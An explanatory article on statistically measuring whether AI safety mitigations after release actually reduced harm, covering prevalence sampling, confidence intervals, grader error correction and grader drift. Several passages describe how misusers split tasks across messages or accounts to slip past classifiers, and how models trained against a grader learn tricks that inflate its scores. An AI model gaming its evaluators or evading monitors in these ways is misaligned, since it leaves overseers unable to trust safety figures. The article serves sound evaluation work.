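# Measuring whether post-deployment AI safety mitigations reduced the detected risk

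## What has to be shown before a mitigation can be said to have worked

In AI safety, a mitigation is a change that a developer makes to an AI system, or to the rules about who may use it and how, to reduce a risk. Developers build many mitigations in before release. They add others after release, when somebody finds that people are misusing a chatbot, image generator or coding agent, or that it is behaving badly. The developer then retrains the model, adds a filter, switches off a feature or bans some accounts, and often announces the percentage by which harmful answers have fallen. Measuring a post-deployment mitigation means finding out whether that figure is right, whether the change caused the fall, and whether anybody is safer as a result.

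Developers accept in principle that they should check whether a mitigation worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up in 2023, describes an "effectiveness assessment" as the step after any mitigation, in which the developer tests whether the measure reduced the risk as much as intended. But *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the science, found important gaps in knowledge of how well technical safeguards work in the real world. It also noted that developers build these safeguards while the models and attackers' methods keep changing.

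### From detection to response

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out steps for handling a risk from discovery to repair, modelled on incident handling in computer security. The developer prepares by deciding in advance which events will trigger a response and who may order one. It then monitors the deployed model through periodic staff tests, automated scans of inputs and outputs, and reports from users and the press. Someone has to sort the alerts, since some are false alarms and some come from the company's own authorised testing. If the problem is real, the developer responds, then tests the repair, restores the service and looks for the root cause.

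The framework divides the response into containment, which limits the damage from the incident, and remediation, which fixes the underlying fault. Suppose someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling their account contains the incident, unless the design is already in circulation. Retraining the model so that it no longer helps with such designs is remediation. The distinction matters for measurement because a ban can stop one person completely without making the model any less likely to help the next.

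Responses come in a handful of kinds, and each disturbs the data in its own way.

- **Retraining** changes the model's own behaviour, usually through further training on examples of refusal or on ratings of its answers. It reaches every user at once and may alter answers on unrelated subjects. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that such training shapes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place, so a reworded request can bring the old answer back.
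- **Input and output filters** leave the model alone and screen what goes in or comes out, often with a classifier, a second model trained to recognise harmful text. Filters produce a running count of blocked items, which is easy to publish and easy to misread.
- **Feature and access restrictions** cap the number of messages, reset long sessions, switch off a tool such as web browsing, or reserve a function for verified users. They reduce the opportunities for misuse. The model's response to any given request may be the same as before.
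- **Account bans** remove particular people, who may come back under another name.
- **Rollback** returns the service to an earlier version of the model. If the developer measured that version while it was live, it already has figures for comparison. Full withdrawal goes further: Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its Galactica model after three days.

Developers usually apply several mitigations together. This is sensible as protection, but it makes their separate effects hard to measure. If a new filter and a retrained model go live in the same week, a later fall in harmful answers can be attributed to the two together, but nobody can tell from the fall alone which one caused it.

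### From an attempt to a harm

Misuse of an AI system involves a chain of events. For example, a fraudster asks a chatbot to write a message impersonating a bank (an attempt), and the chatbot writes it (a harmful output). The message reaches a customer (exposure), who sends the fraudster money (real-world harm). Many cases stop at each step, such as when the chatbot refuses, the fraudster never sends the message, or the customer deletes it.

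The gap between output and exposure depends on the product. In an ordinary chat, the user reads the reply as soon as it appears, so the two almost coincide. With an image generator attached to a social network, such as xAI's Grok, a picture may reach anywhere from no one to millions of people.

Most published figures concern harmful outputs, because a developer can grade what the model wrote from its own logs but seldom learns what happened next. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) distinguish information about how people use AI from information about incidents and impacts. They argue that without the second kind it is impossible to know whether measures to govern AI work. At the time, incident reports came only from voluntary programmes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) drew much the same distinction and found that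 even usage data was collected inconsistently and rarely to a standard.

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a study that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured dozens of models on 14 behaviours. Fried and Mills reported in *AI safety gaps* (2026) that the leading models were less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most would still help with tasks such as a farewell note when the user was plainly distressed. The study is good evidence about the models' outputs, but because the users were simulated, it cannot show how many real people came to less harm.

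A fall in harmful outputs is evidence that harm fell if the remaining outputs are no more dangerous on average than the ones that disappeared, but this often looks doubtful. A filter may stop curious users who would have done nothing with the answer, while determined users rephrase and get through. Harmful outputs could then fall by 90% with hardly any change in the number of victims.

### Three separate claims

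The sentence "our update halved harmful answers" can carry any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that *the measured rate fell*. To support it, a developer needs two measurements that use the same unit, the same definition of harm and the same grader, meaning the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an item counts as harmful. The samples also need to be large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

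To claim that the mitigation caused the rate to fall, the developer also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened in the same period without the mitigation. School holidays, a news story or a new product may also move the rate. A mitigation can work well even while the rate rises, if attempts surge for some other reason and would have done more damage without the mitigation.

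The claim that *total harm fell* is the one the public cares about. Whether it is true depends on how much people use the system, how severe the remaining cases are, and whether the misuse moved to another service.

LinkedIn's campaign against "AI slop", low-quality machine-written posts, shows why a reported fall may not establish that a particular mitigation worked. At the end of July 2026 the company added a button for reporting such posts and announced that it was withdrawing its own tool for rewriting posts with AI. In August its chief product officer announced that members' views of what LinkedIn classified as slop were 40% lower than a few weeks earlier, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). LinkedIn credited both member reports and changes to its detection systems, so the fall can't be attributed to either one alone.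 If LinkedIn also used the changed detection system to count views of slop, the earlier and later figures aren't directly comparable. TechSpot also pointed out that LinkedIn had not said whether the total volume of AI-generated content was falling.

GPTZero, an outside company that sells AI detection, got a different result when it analysed posts from the feeds of people using its browser extension. The share of LinkedIn posts that it flagged as AI-written rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) also gives 42% for July to October as a whole, so a large drop after the button arrived is unlikely.

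These results are compatible because LinkedIn counted views and GPTZero counted distinct posts. The platform may be showing machine-written posts to fewer people while members write as many as before. AI-written posts are also a broader category than slop, and people who install an AI detector are not a random sample of LinkedIn's members. Views are the better measure if the concern is what readers see, but LinkedIn's figure would need an independent grader before outsiders should rely on it.

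Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026) that LinkedIn said it had blocked billions of automated comment attempts within a few months. Such a count measures enforcement. It rises when the filter improves but also when attackers try harder, and it leaves out the comments that got through.

### Choosing what to count

A developer first has to choose whether to count messages, conversations, users or views, because the choice can determine whether a mitigation appears to have worked. In a hypothetical service, 1,000 users each receive 20 replies in a week. Ten of them get five harmful replies each, so 50 of the 20,000 replies (0.25%) are harmful and 1% of users are affected. After retraining, the same ten users get one harmful reply each. The rate per message has fallen by 80%, but the rate per user has not changed. The rate per user matters more for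 self-harm instructions, since a single reply may be enough to cause harm. The rate per message is also useful when damage builds up through repetition, as it might when a chatbot feeds a delusion. OpenAI has published figures on mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT both per user and per message.

A measurement can miss misuse altogether if its unit of analysis is too small. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people get past classifiers by splitting a harmful task into steps that look innocent, or by spreading the steps over several accounts. A grader that reads one message at a time will pass every step. Reading whole conversations catches tasks split across messages, but catching those spread over several accounts requires linking the accounts.

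The harmful share of conversations can also fall just because the denominator, the total number of conversations, has grown. If a service with 10 million conversations a month, 10,000 of them harmful, signs up a school system that adds 10 million conversations about homework, the harmful share drops from 0.10% to 0.05% even though the number of harmful conversations is unchanged. One remedy is to use a narrower denominator, such as conversations that touch on the risky subject, and to keep its definition fixed.

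Growth in use causes the opposite problem, because total harm can rise even when the harmful share has really fallen. In the invented figures below, the harmful share halves while use triples.

| | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harmful share | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Harmful conversations | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmful conversations at the old share | 10,000 | 30,000 |

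The measured rate of harmful conversations fell, and if nothing else changed the rate, the mitigation prevented 15,000 of them. The total number still rose by 5,000 from the month before because use grew. A developer or critic who reports only the rate or only the total leaves out either the increase or the benefit, so a fair account has to give both numbers along with the volume of use.

Severity is hard to include in such a calculation. In *Hard Questions*, Schultz (2018), who then led data analytics at Facebook, gave the company's conceptual formula as views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view. He conceded that Facebook could not compare impacts numerically, because nobody knows how many views of graphic violence equal one view of terrorist propaganda. Facebook instead sorted harms into categories and ranked them by urgency. For AI systems, the same approach means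 reporting severe cases separately. If mild cases fall from 900 to 400 while severe ones rise from 100 to 150, the total falls by 45%, but the situation may well be worse.

Every mitigation also has a downside that should be reported alongside its benefit. Overblocking means refusing or blocking legitimate requests, such as an ordinary medical question that a newly cautious model declines. Unless overblocking is measured, the easiest way to get a good safety figure is to refuse nearly everything. In the example above, a filter that wrongly refuses 0.5% of conversations would turn away about 150,000 a month, ten for each harmful one it prevents. Most people would accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent mildly rude jokes.

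### How social platforms came to measure what people saw

Social networks faced these problems before AI developers did. The obvious things for them to measure were how much content they removed and how quickly. Schultz argued against using speed as the main measure, because a hateful post that a million people see in ten minutes does far more damage than one that ten people see in half an hour. Facebook preferred prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules.

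Facebook's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares measuring prevalence to measuring air quality. Regulators sample the air to work out the concentration of a pollutant, and Facebook samples views and has reviewers label the content. People may see a harmful post because the platform detects it late, review takes time, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody notices it. A sample of views includes the posts that the platform never catches, which a count of removals leaves out.

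Prevalence figures can serve as public relations. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, October 2021) reported that hate speech made up about 0.05% of content viewed, or 5 views in 10,000, after falling by almost half in nine months. Engadget described the post as an attempt to shift the narrative after whistleblower Frances Haugen testified and internal documents leaked. The figure came from the company under criticism, which is a reason for caution but does not make it wrong. The fall also does not by itself show which of Facebook's measures was responsible.

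The image-sharing site Pinterest used to judge its progress largely by user reports, and VentureBeat relayed its announcement that reports of violating content per impression had fallen 52% since autumn 2019. *How Pinterest Built a Real‑Time Radar for Violative Content using AI* (Farooq, Manickavasagam and Dobi, 2025) explains that user reports miss some harms. Stigma keeps people from reporting harms such as self-harm, and people who look for harmful content do not report it. Pinterest also ran prevalence studies, with at least two human reviewers for each item, but only about every six months. Comparisons before and after an intervention were slow and, in the words of Pinterest's engineers, "often hard to trust".

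Since then Pinterest has measured prevalence daily. The system draws a sample from the day's views, and a language model that reads text and images labels each item against the written policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define the quantity as

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it does not. Suppose a site has a million views in a day and two violating images, one with 990 views and one with 10. Prevalence is 0.1%. Deleting the less popular image halves the number of violating images and lowers prevalence by one percent of its value.

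Two of Pinterest's design choices carry over directly to AI systems. First, Pinterest labels content with a separate model from those that enforce its rules. The enforcement models' risk scores help to choose which items to label, but the calculation corrects for that choice, so a change in enforcement thresholds does not by itself shift the estimate. Second, the labels trigger no action against any user, which keeps measurement separate from enforcement. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, so a fall in reports, like the one Pinterest once announced, is poor evidence that people saw less violating content. They also propose measuring user reach alongside prevalence. User reach is the share of the day's users who saw at least one violating item.

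An AI developer can do something similar with a sample of the deployed system's real conversations and actions. For a private chatbot, the natural unit is the conversation or the user, since each reply normally has one reader. Privacy is a harder obstacle than on a public platform, because a person or another system has to read messages that users believed only the chatbot would see. Outsiders may also not see the full results. Pinterest, for example, publishes its results mostly in relative terms and keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders cannot estimate how many people were affected.

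### A plan written before the mitigation ships

A developer who makes the choices above after seeing the data can pick the combination that looks best. With four units, several possible time windows and a couple of graders to choose from, some combination will probably show an improvement whether or not there was one. Developers can avoid this problem by writing down their choices before the mitigation goes live, as researchers do in clinical trials.

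Developers' published policies tend to be vague about what would show that a mitigation worked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those policies, gave one framework 23% for its monitoring of whether safeguards stay effective. That framework mentioned updating mitigations based on monitoring after release but did not clearly commit the developer to measuring the mitigations, and the reviewers wanted more detail on what would require an update.

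A usable plan can fit on a page. The example below is for a hypothetical chatbot that has been writing phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.

| Item | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Weekly share of conversations in which the chatbot writes a usable phishing message, with the absolute number and the number of users beside it |
| Grader | One version of a language model with fixed written instructions, separate from the new filter; human reviewers recheck a random sample |
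| Baseline | The eight full weeks before launch, which the same grader labels |
| Expected effect | A fall from 0.10% to 0.05% within two weeks |
| Cost | Refusals of legitimate requests, such as security training for staff, rise by no more than 0.2 percentage points |
| Failure | The share stays above 0.075% after four weeks, or refusals pass the limit |

The baseline should reach back to ordinary weeks before the problem spiked. Developers tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and a spike often subsides by itself, so almost any mitigation will seem to succeed if the baseline covers only the week of the spike.

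The grader should be independent of the mitigation in training as well as in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on how monitoring can become unreliable when developers optimise a system using the monitor's scores. A model that has learned to satisfy one grader may score well with that grader and worse with others. Even independent graders make mistakes, and for rare events those mistakes can be larger than the effect being measured.

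The expected effect determines how large the sample must be. For each new measure, Pinterest's engineers decide what weekly change they need to detect, estimate the starting rate from a small pilot or a similar policy, and calculate how many labels they need. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, they can typically detect shifts of 5% to 6.5% of the average level. A developer that can collect only a few hundred labels should find out before launch that it could not detect even a halving of the rate.

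Companies have more reason to leave blank the part of the plan that covers what happens if the mitigation fails than any other part. It should name the person who will decide on the response, such as a stronger filter, a rollback or a public correction. Someone outside the product team should hold a dated copy of the plan.

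## Estimating a rare failure rate before and after

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 5 of every 10,000 conversations, and a mitigation halves that rate. To confirm the drop, a developer needs roughly 94,000 correctly labelled conversations from before the change and as many from after it. People cannot read that many quickly, so developers usually use a language model to grade them. The model's grading errors can hide most of the drop, or make the rate appear to fall when it didn't.

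### Margins of error for small rates

The simplest design is a random sample of production traffic, in which every conversation from the period has the same chance of selection. If reviewers find x harmful conversations among n, the estimated rate is p̂ = x / n. Another sample would give a somewhat different figure, so the developer should also report a 95% confidence interval, a range whose method captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is

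p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

This interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. When harm is rare, the margin is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so precision depends on x, the number of harmful conversations found, and hardly at all on how many harmless ones the reviewers read. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, recommends roughly 100 positives for an error of no more than 20%. If 5 in 10,000 conversations are harmful, reviewers would need to read about 200,000 to find 100 harmful ones.

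The Wald interval misbehaves when the count is small. With one harmful conversation it extends below zero, and with none it has no width at all. The Wilson interval is a better default for a simple random sample:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 5 of 10,000 sampled conversations are harmful, the 95% Wald interval for the rate is 0.6 to 9.4 per 10,000, and the Wilson interval is 2.1 to 11.7. With either interval, the developer can't tell whether the rate is 3 or 9 per 10,000.

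Both formulas treat conversations as independent. If one user accounts for forty of the harmful conversations, the sample holds much less information than the same number of independent conversations would. The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples users at random and keeps each user's conversations together. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, recalculates the rate each time, and uses the spread of the results to set the interval.

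After a mitigation, the developer may find no harmful conversations in a sample of n. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so the developer can rule out any rate above 3/n with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. If the baseline was 5 per 10,000, finding no harmful conversations in 10,000 is good evidence of improvement, because it rules out rates above 3 per 10,000. Finding none in 2,000 only rules out rates above 15 per 10,000, and a chatbot that had not improved would produce that result 37% of the time. To show that a rate is below one in a million, a developer needs three million conversations with no harmful ones among them. If the grader catches only half of harmful conversations, the limit doubles to 6/n.

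### The sample a comparison needs

A comparison of two periods has to allow for error in both. The sample size depends on the significance level, which is the chance of announcing a change when there was none, and on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of the expected size. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general formula for comparing two groups, which for two rates becomes

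n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of conversations in each period, p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates before and after, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The first term is about 7.85. For a fall from 0.0005 to 0.00025, the term in square brackets is about 0.00075 and the squared difference is 0.0000000625, so n is about 94,000. The expected number of harmful conversations is then about 47 in the first sample and 24 in the second.

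Small improvements are much more expensive to detect than large ones, as the same formula shows for a baseline of 5 per 10,000.

| Rate after the mitigation | Fall | Conversations needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 per 10,000 | 25% | 439,000 |
| 2.5 per 10,000 | 50% | 94,000 |
| 1.25 per 10,000 | 75% | 35,000 |
| 0.5 per 10,000 | 90% | 21,000 |

The last row is only a rough guide because it leaves about one expected case in the second sample. A higher baseline rate reduces the sample size needed. The hypothetical phishing plan needs about 47,000 conversations per period to detect the expected fall from 0.10% to 0.05%.

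These are minimum figures. Real rates drift from day to day with things like news and changing topics, and neighbouring days resemble each other. If each day's figure correlates at 0.3 with the previous day's, the variance of a seven-day average is about 50% higher than the simple formula gives. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues treat their own version of the formula as a best case and check it against past changes in Pinterest's figures.

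The formula also assumes a single test on a date the developer fixed in advance. A team that checks the dashboard every morning and stops at the first significant result will get a false alarm far more than 5% of the time. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a 5% test after every new observation and got false alarms in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Teams that want to check continuously can use "anytime-valid" tests, which keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often somebody checks.

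### When most of the flags are false

So far every label has been correct. A real grader has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. The flags are a mixture from both groups:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Take a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, which sounds excellent, and run it on a million conversations in each period.

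| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 500 | 250 |
| Harmful and flagged | 450 | 225 |
| Harmless but flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total flags | about 1,450 | about 1,225 |

The mitigation halved harm, but flags fell by only about 15%. The grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, and there are so many harmless conversations that these errors outnumber the real cases. As a result, only 31% of flags were correct before the mitigation and 18% after it. Better sensitivity would barely improve these figures. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false flags, while requiring a minimum sensitivity.

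Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for disease screening, where the same problem arises. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it by solving the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Before the mitigation, the correction gives (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00045 / 0.899, or 0.05%. The same calculation on the later flags gives 0.025%, so the correction recovers the halving. The correction is undefined when the grader flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero.

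The developer has to know the specificity very precisely, because an error of 0.02 percentage points can make a moderately successful mitigation look highly effective or disappointing. Suppose the true specificity is 99.90%. If the developer estimates it at 99.88%, the corrected rates show a fall of 90%, but if the estimate is 99.92%, they show a fall of 35%.

The absolute fall is much sturdier. If the grader's error rates are the same in both periods, subtracting one corrected rate from the other gives

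true rate before − true rate after = (flagged rate before − flagged rate after) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The specificity now appears only in the denominator, where a small error hardly matters, so all three estimates of it give a fall of about 2.5 per 10,000. A developer who knows the specificity only roughly can therefore defend the absolute fall but not the percentage. The absolute fall is still reliable only if the specificity stays constant. If it rose from 99.90% to 99.92% after the mitigation, flags would fall by about the same 15% even if harm had not changed.

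Anyone who reports a corrected rate should include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build their interval on this variance:

variance = [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate, p is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and n is the number of conversations the grader labelled. Humans labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful conversations to estimate Se and Sp. The three terms are the sampling error in the flags, the uncertainty about specificity and the uncertainty about sensitivity.

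With a million conversations labelled by the grader above, and human labels on 10,000 harmless and 200 harmful ones, the estimate is 5 per 10,000 with a margin of about ±7. More than 98% of the variance comes from the specificity term. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of human label would narrow the interval most. For rare harms, labelling more harmless conversations almost always narrows it most.

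The correction works better when the event is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a language model that judged whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, but the specificity was estimated from only 94 pairs. For a harm with a rate of 0.05%, 94 harmless conversations would be far too few to estimate specificity usefully.

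Correcting a figure also adds noise, so Pinterest does not do it routinely. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about 10% of the measured rate. In the example it is about 70%, so the developer would have to correct the figure or find a better design.

### Getting by with fewer human labels

Several designs reduce the number of conversations humans have to read. The approximate requirements below are for the fall from 5 to 2.5 per 10,000 and assume that the human labels are correct.

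| Design | Human labels before | Human labels after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 94,000 | 94,000 |
| Stratified by risk score | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| Machine grader first, humans review every flag | 150 | 130 |

In stratified sampling, the analyst uses a classifier's risk score to divide traffic into groups and reads proportionately more from the risky ones. Weighting each group by its real share of traffic then removes the distortion:

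estimated rate = Σ Wₕ × (xₕ / nₕ)

Wₕ is group h's share of all traffic, nₕ is the number of conversations that reviewers read from it, and xₕ is the number they found harmful. The table assumes that the riskiest 1% of conversations have a harm rate of 4% and the rest a rate of 0.01%. YouTube's method, as Liu describes it, samples each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its expected prevalence, so here reviewers would read the risky group at twenty times the rate of the other. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. At Pinterest, sampling by risk score as well as by views found 6 to 11 times as many violations.

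Sampling too heavily toward high-scoring cases can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very aggressive weighting made the interval 2.9 times wider than moderate weighting did, because a few low-score cases with very large weights dominated the estimate. This matters particularly after a mitigation, when determined users may learn to write requests that the classifier scores as harmless. Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample in proportion to ordinary traffic, so that such requests still have a reasonable chance of being included.

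The cheapest design in the table uses a machine grader as a first pass. The grader reads about 105,000 conversations in each period, and humans review everything it flags. This review removes the false flags, which solves the specificity problem. Dividing the number of confirmed cases by the grader's sensitivity then estimates the total. The design has a serious weakness because nobody reads the conversations that the grader missed. If the mitigation halved the grader's sensitivity without changing the failure rate, confirmed cases would still halve.

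Checking for harmful conversations that the grader missed is laborious, since only about one unflagged conversation in 20,000 is harmful. Setting the grader to flag generously helps. With 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would miss one harmful conversation in a hundred, and humans would review about 1,100 flags per period, which is still a small job. The developer should also have people read a sample of unflagged conversations, mostly those that came closest to being flagged.

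Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced, combines a large set of machine labels with a small set that both humans and the machine have labelled. The machine labels give a first estimate and the overlap shows how far off it is. The tuned version, known as PPI++, is

estimated rate = human average + λ × (machine average on the large set − machine average on the small set)

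where λ sets how much weight the machine labels get. Even a bad grader does not bias the estimate, provided that the small set is a random sample of the same traffic. A good grader makes the estimate more precise. Chen, Guo and Li offer a rule of thumb: the need for human labels falls by about R², the squared correlation between machine and human labels. For yes-or-no labels it follows from the error rates:

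R² = p(Se − f)² / [ (1 − p) × f(1 − f) ]

For the grader in the example, R² is 0.28 before the mitigation and 0.17 after it, so tuned prediction-powered inference reduces the number of human labels needed by only about a quarter. False flags are again the reason, and a specificity of 99.99% would raise the pre-mitigation R² to 0.74. The original, untuned version sets λ to 1, and with this grader it would need about twice as many human labels as an estimate that doesn't use the grader. Prediction-powered inference is more useful for common failures than for very rare ones, although developers can combine it with stratified sampling.

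### When the grader changes between the two periods

Developers can easily change their definition of harm or their grader between the before and after measurements, by rewriting a policy or moving to a newer model. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier system cards (its published safety reports) are generally not directly comparable with the new scores unless both appear in the same table.

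A newer grader may also differ unpredictably from the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared successive versions of several graders. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on one benchmark from 46% to 62%, while successive MiniMax releases showed no reliable improvement. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the sensitivities of two leading models differed by 18 percentage points on the same expert-labelled items. Swapping one for the other would change the measured rate by more than many mitigations do.

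The first remedy is to keep the grader's model version, written instructions and flagging threshold fixed for the whole comparison. If a change is unavoidable, the developer should keep the old sample and label it again with the new grader, because otherwise nobody can separate the effect of the new grader from the change in traffic. Suppose the old grader flagged 145 conversations per 100,000 before a mitigation and the new one flags 80 per 100,000 after it. If the new grader flags 100 per 100,000 in the old sample, then the change of grader caused 45 of the 65 fewer flags per 100,000, and the change in traffic caused only 20.

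Outside providers sometimes update a grader model without notice. To detect this, Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current grader rescores at regular intervals. The items never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. Li tested the method on a real change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the grader's instructions stricter, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

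Checking whether a frozen grader still suits new kinds of conversation requires fresh human labels, because an anchor set cannot show this. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for an unchanged grader's loss of agreement with humans when the material changes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check in which people label about 300 new items, spread across the grader's verdicts. The check compares the grader's disagreement with humans to the humans' disagreement with one another. A developer measuring rare harms, which that service did not have to do, would need to take many more items from flagged and nearly flagged conversations.

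### When the mitigation changes what failures look like

A mitigation that works as designed can make an old grader less accurate, because retraining often teaches a model to apologise, add warnings or adopt a cautious tone. The model may do all of this and still give the harmful answer.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety graders by showing them two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start. The right verdict was a tie, but most graders preferred the copy with the apology, one of them by almost 98 percentage points. The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, as in a realistic comparison, but an apology still shifted the result by 10 points or more for several graders. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a developer should test that before relying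 on them.

Style alone can have a similar effect. When *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote harmful answers as stories, human judgements barely changed, but the share of harmful answers that one safety grader missed rose by 24 percentage points. If a mitigation lowered a grader's sensitivity by the same amount, from 90% to 66%, confirmed cases would fall by 27% with no reduction in harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that graders validated on one model's outputs became less reliable on other models and defences.

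Researchers disagree about how far an analyst can reuse old measurements of a grader. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the mix of cases changes, if the grader's errors depend only on whether an item is truly positive, while prediction-powered inference can become biased under the same change. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance of the two when the human-labelled set is a random sample of the same data.

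The condition that Lee and colleagues set is hard to meet, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when it fails. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but uncorrected scores from Mistral Large, the grader, put Gemma about 13 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using a single set of error rates for both models, widened that false deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points.

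These were exam answers and the grader was poor, so the size of the error may not carry over to safety work. The lesson about reuse still applies, because a model before and after retraining is in effect two models. The developer should estimate sensitivity and specificity again from the new version's conversations, and report both the old and new estimates with their intervals. Having the new labels removes the main argument for reusing the old ones.

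### When the grader also trains or filters the model

A developer may use the same grader to build a mitigation and to evaluate it. If the mitigation is a filter that blocks everything the grader flags, the evaluation is circular, because the grader will flag nothing in the remaining output, whatever it contains. In the earlier example, detected cases would fall from 450 to zero, while the 50 harmful conversations that the grader missed would still reach users.

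Training against a grader inflates scores more subtly, and recent studies have tried to measure this. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models to write better instructions and scored them with the training grader and two outside graders. The smallest model gained 13.2 points with the training grader and about 9.2 with each outside grader. In *Autorubric* (2026), a gain of 0.039 shrank to 0.023 with an independent grader, but the comparison also used newly generated answers, so the grader may not explain the whole difference. The inflation doesn't always appear, as *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found a larger gain with a grader from another company, 0.129 compared with 0.069, though on just 12 tasks.

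Even an independent grader may not be enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against one type of grader learned tricks that also earned high scores on a popular benchmark with a different grader. Different language models can make the same mistakes, so people have to provide some of the final labels.

Reusing the same test items causes a related problem even when the grader is perfect. A developer that tries ten filter settings and keeps the best will pick one whose score is partly luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this in systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. When 16 items guided the choice, scores on those items exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Comparing the old and new versions on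 64 unused items removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### When traffic leaves the sample

The last threat to a comparison is missing data. Some customers have agreements under which the developer does not keep their conversations, so nobody can sample them later. These agreements may be growing more common for the most capable models. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) lists an OpenAI announcement of August 19, 2026, titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models".

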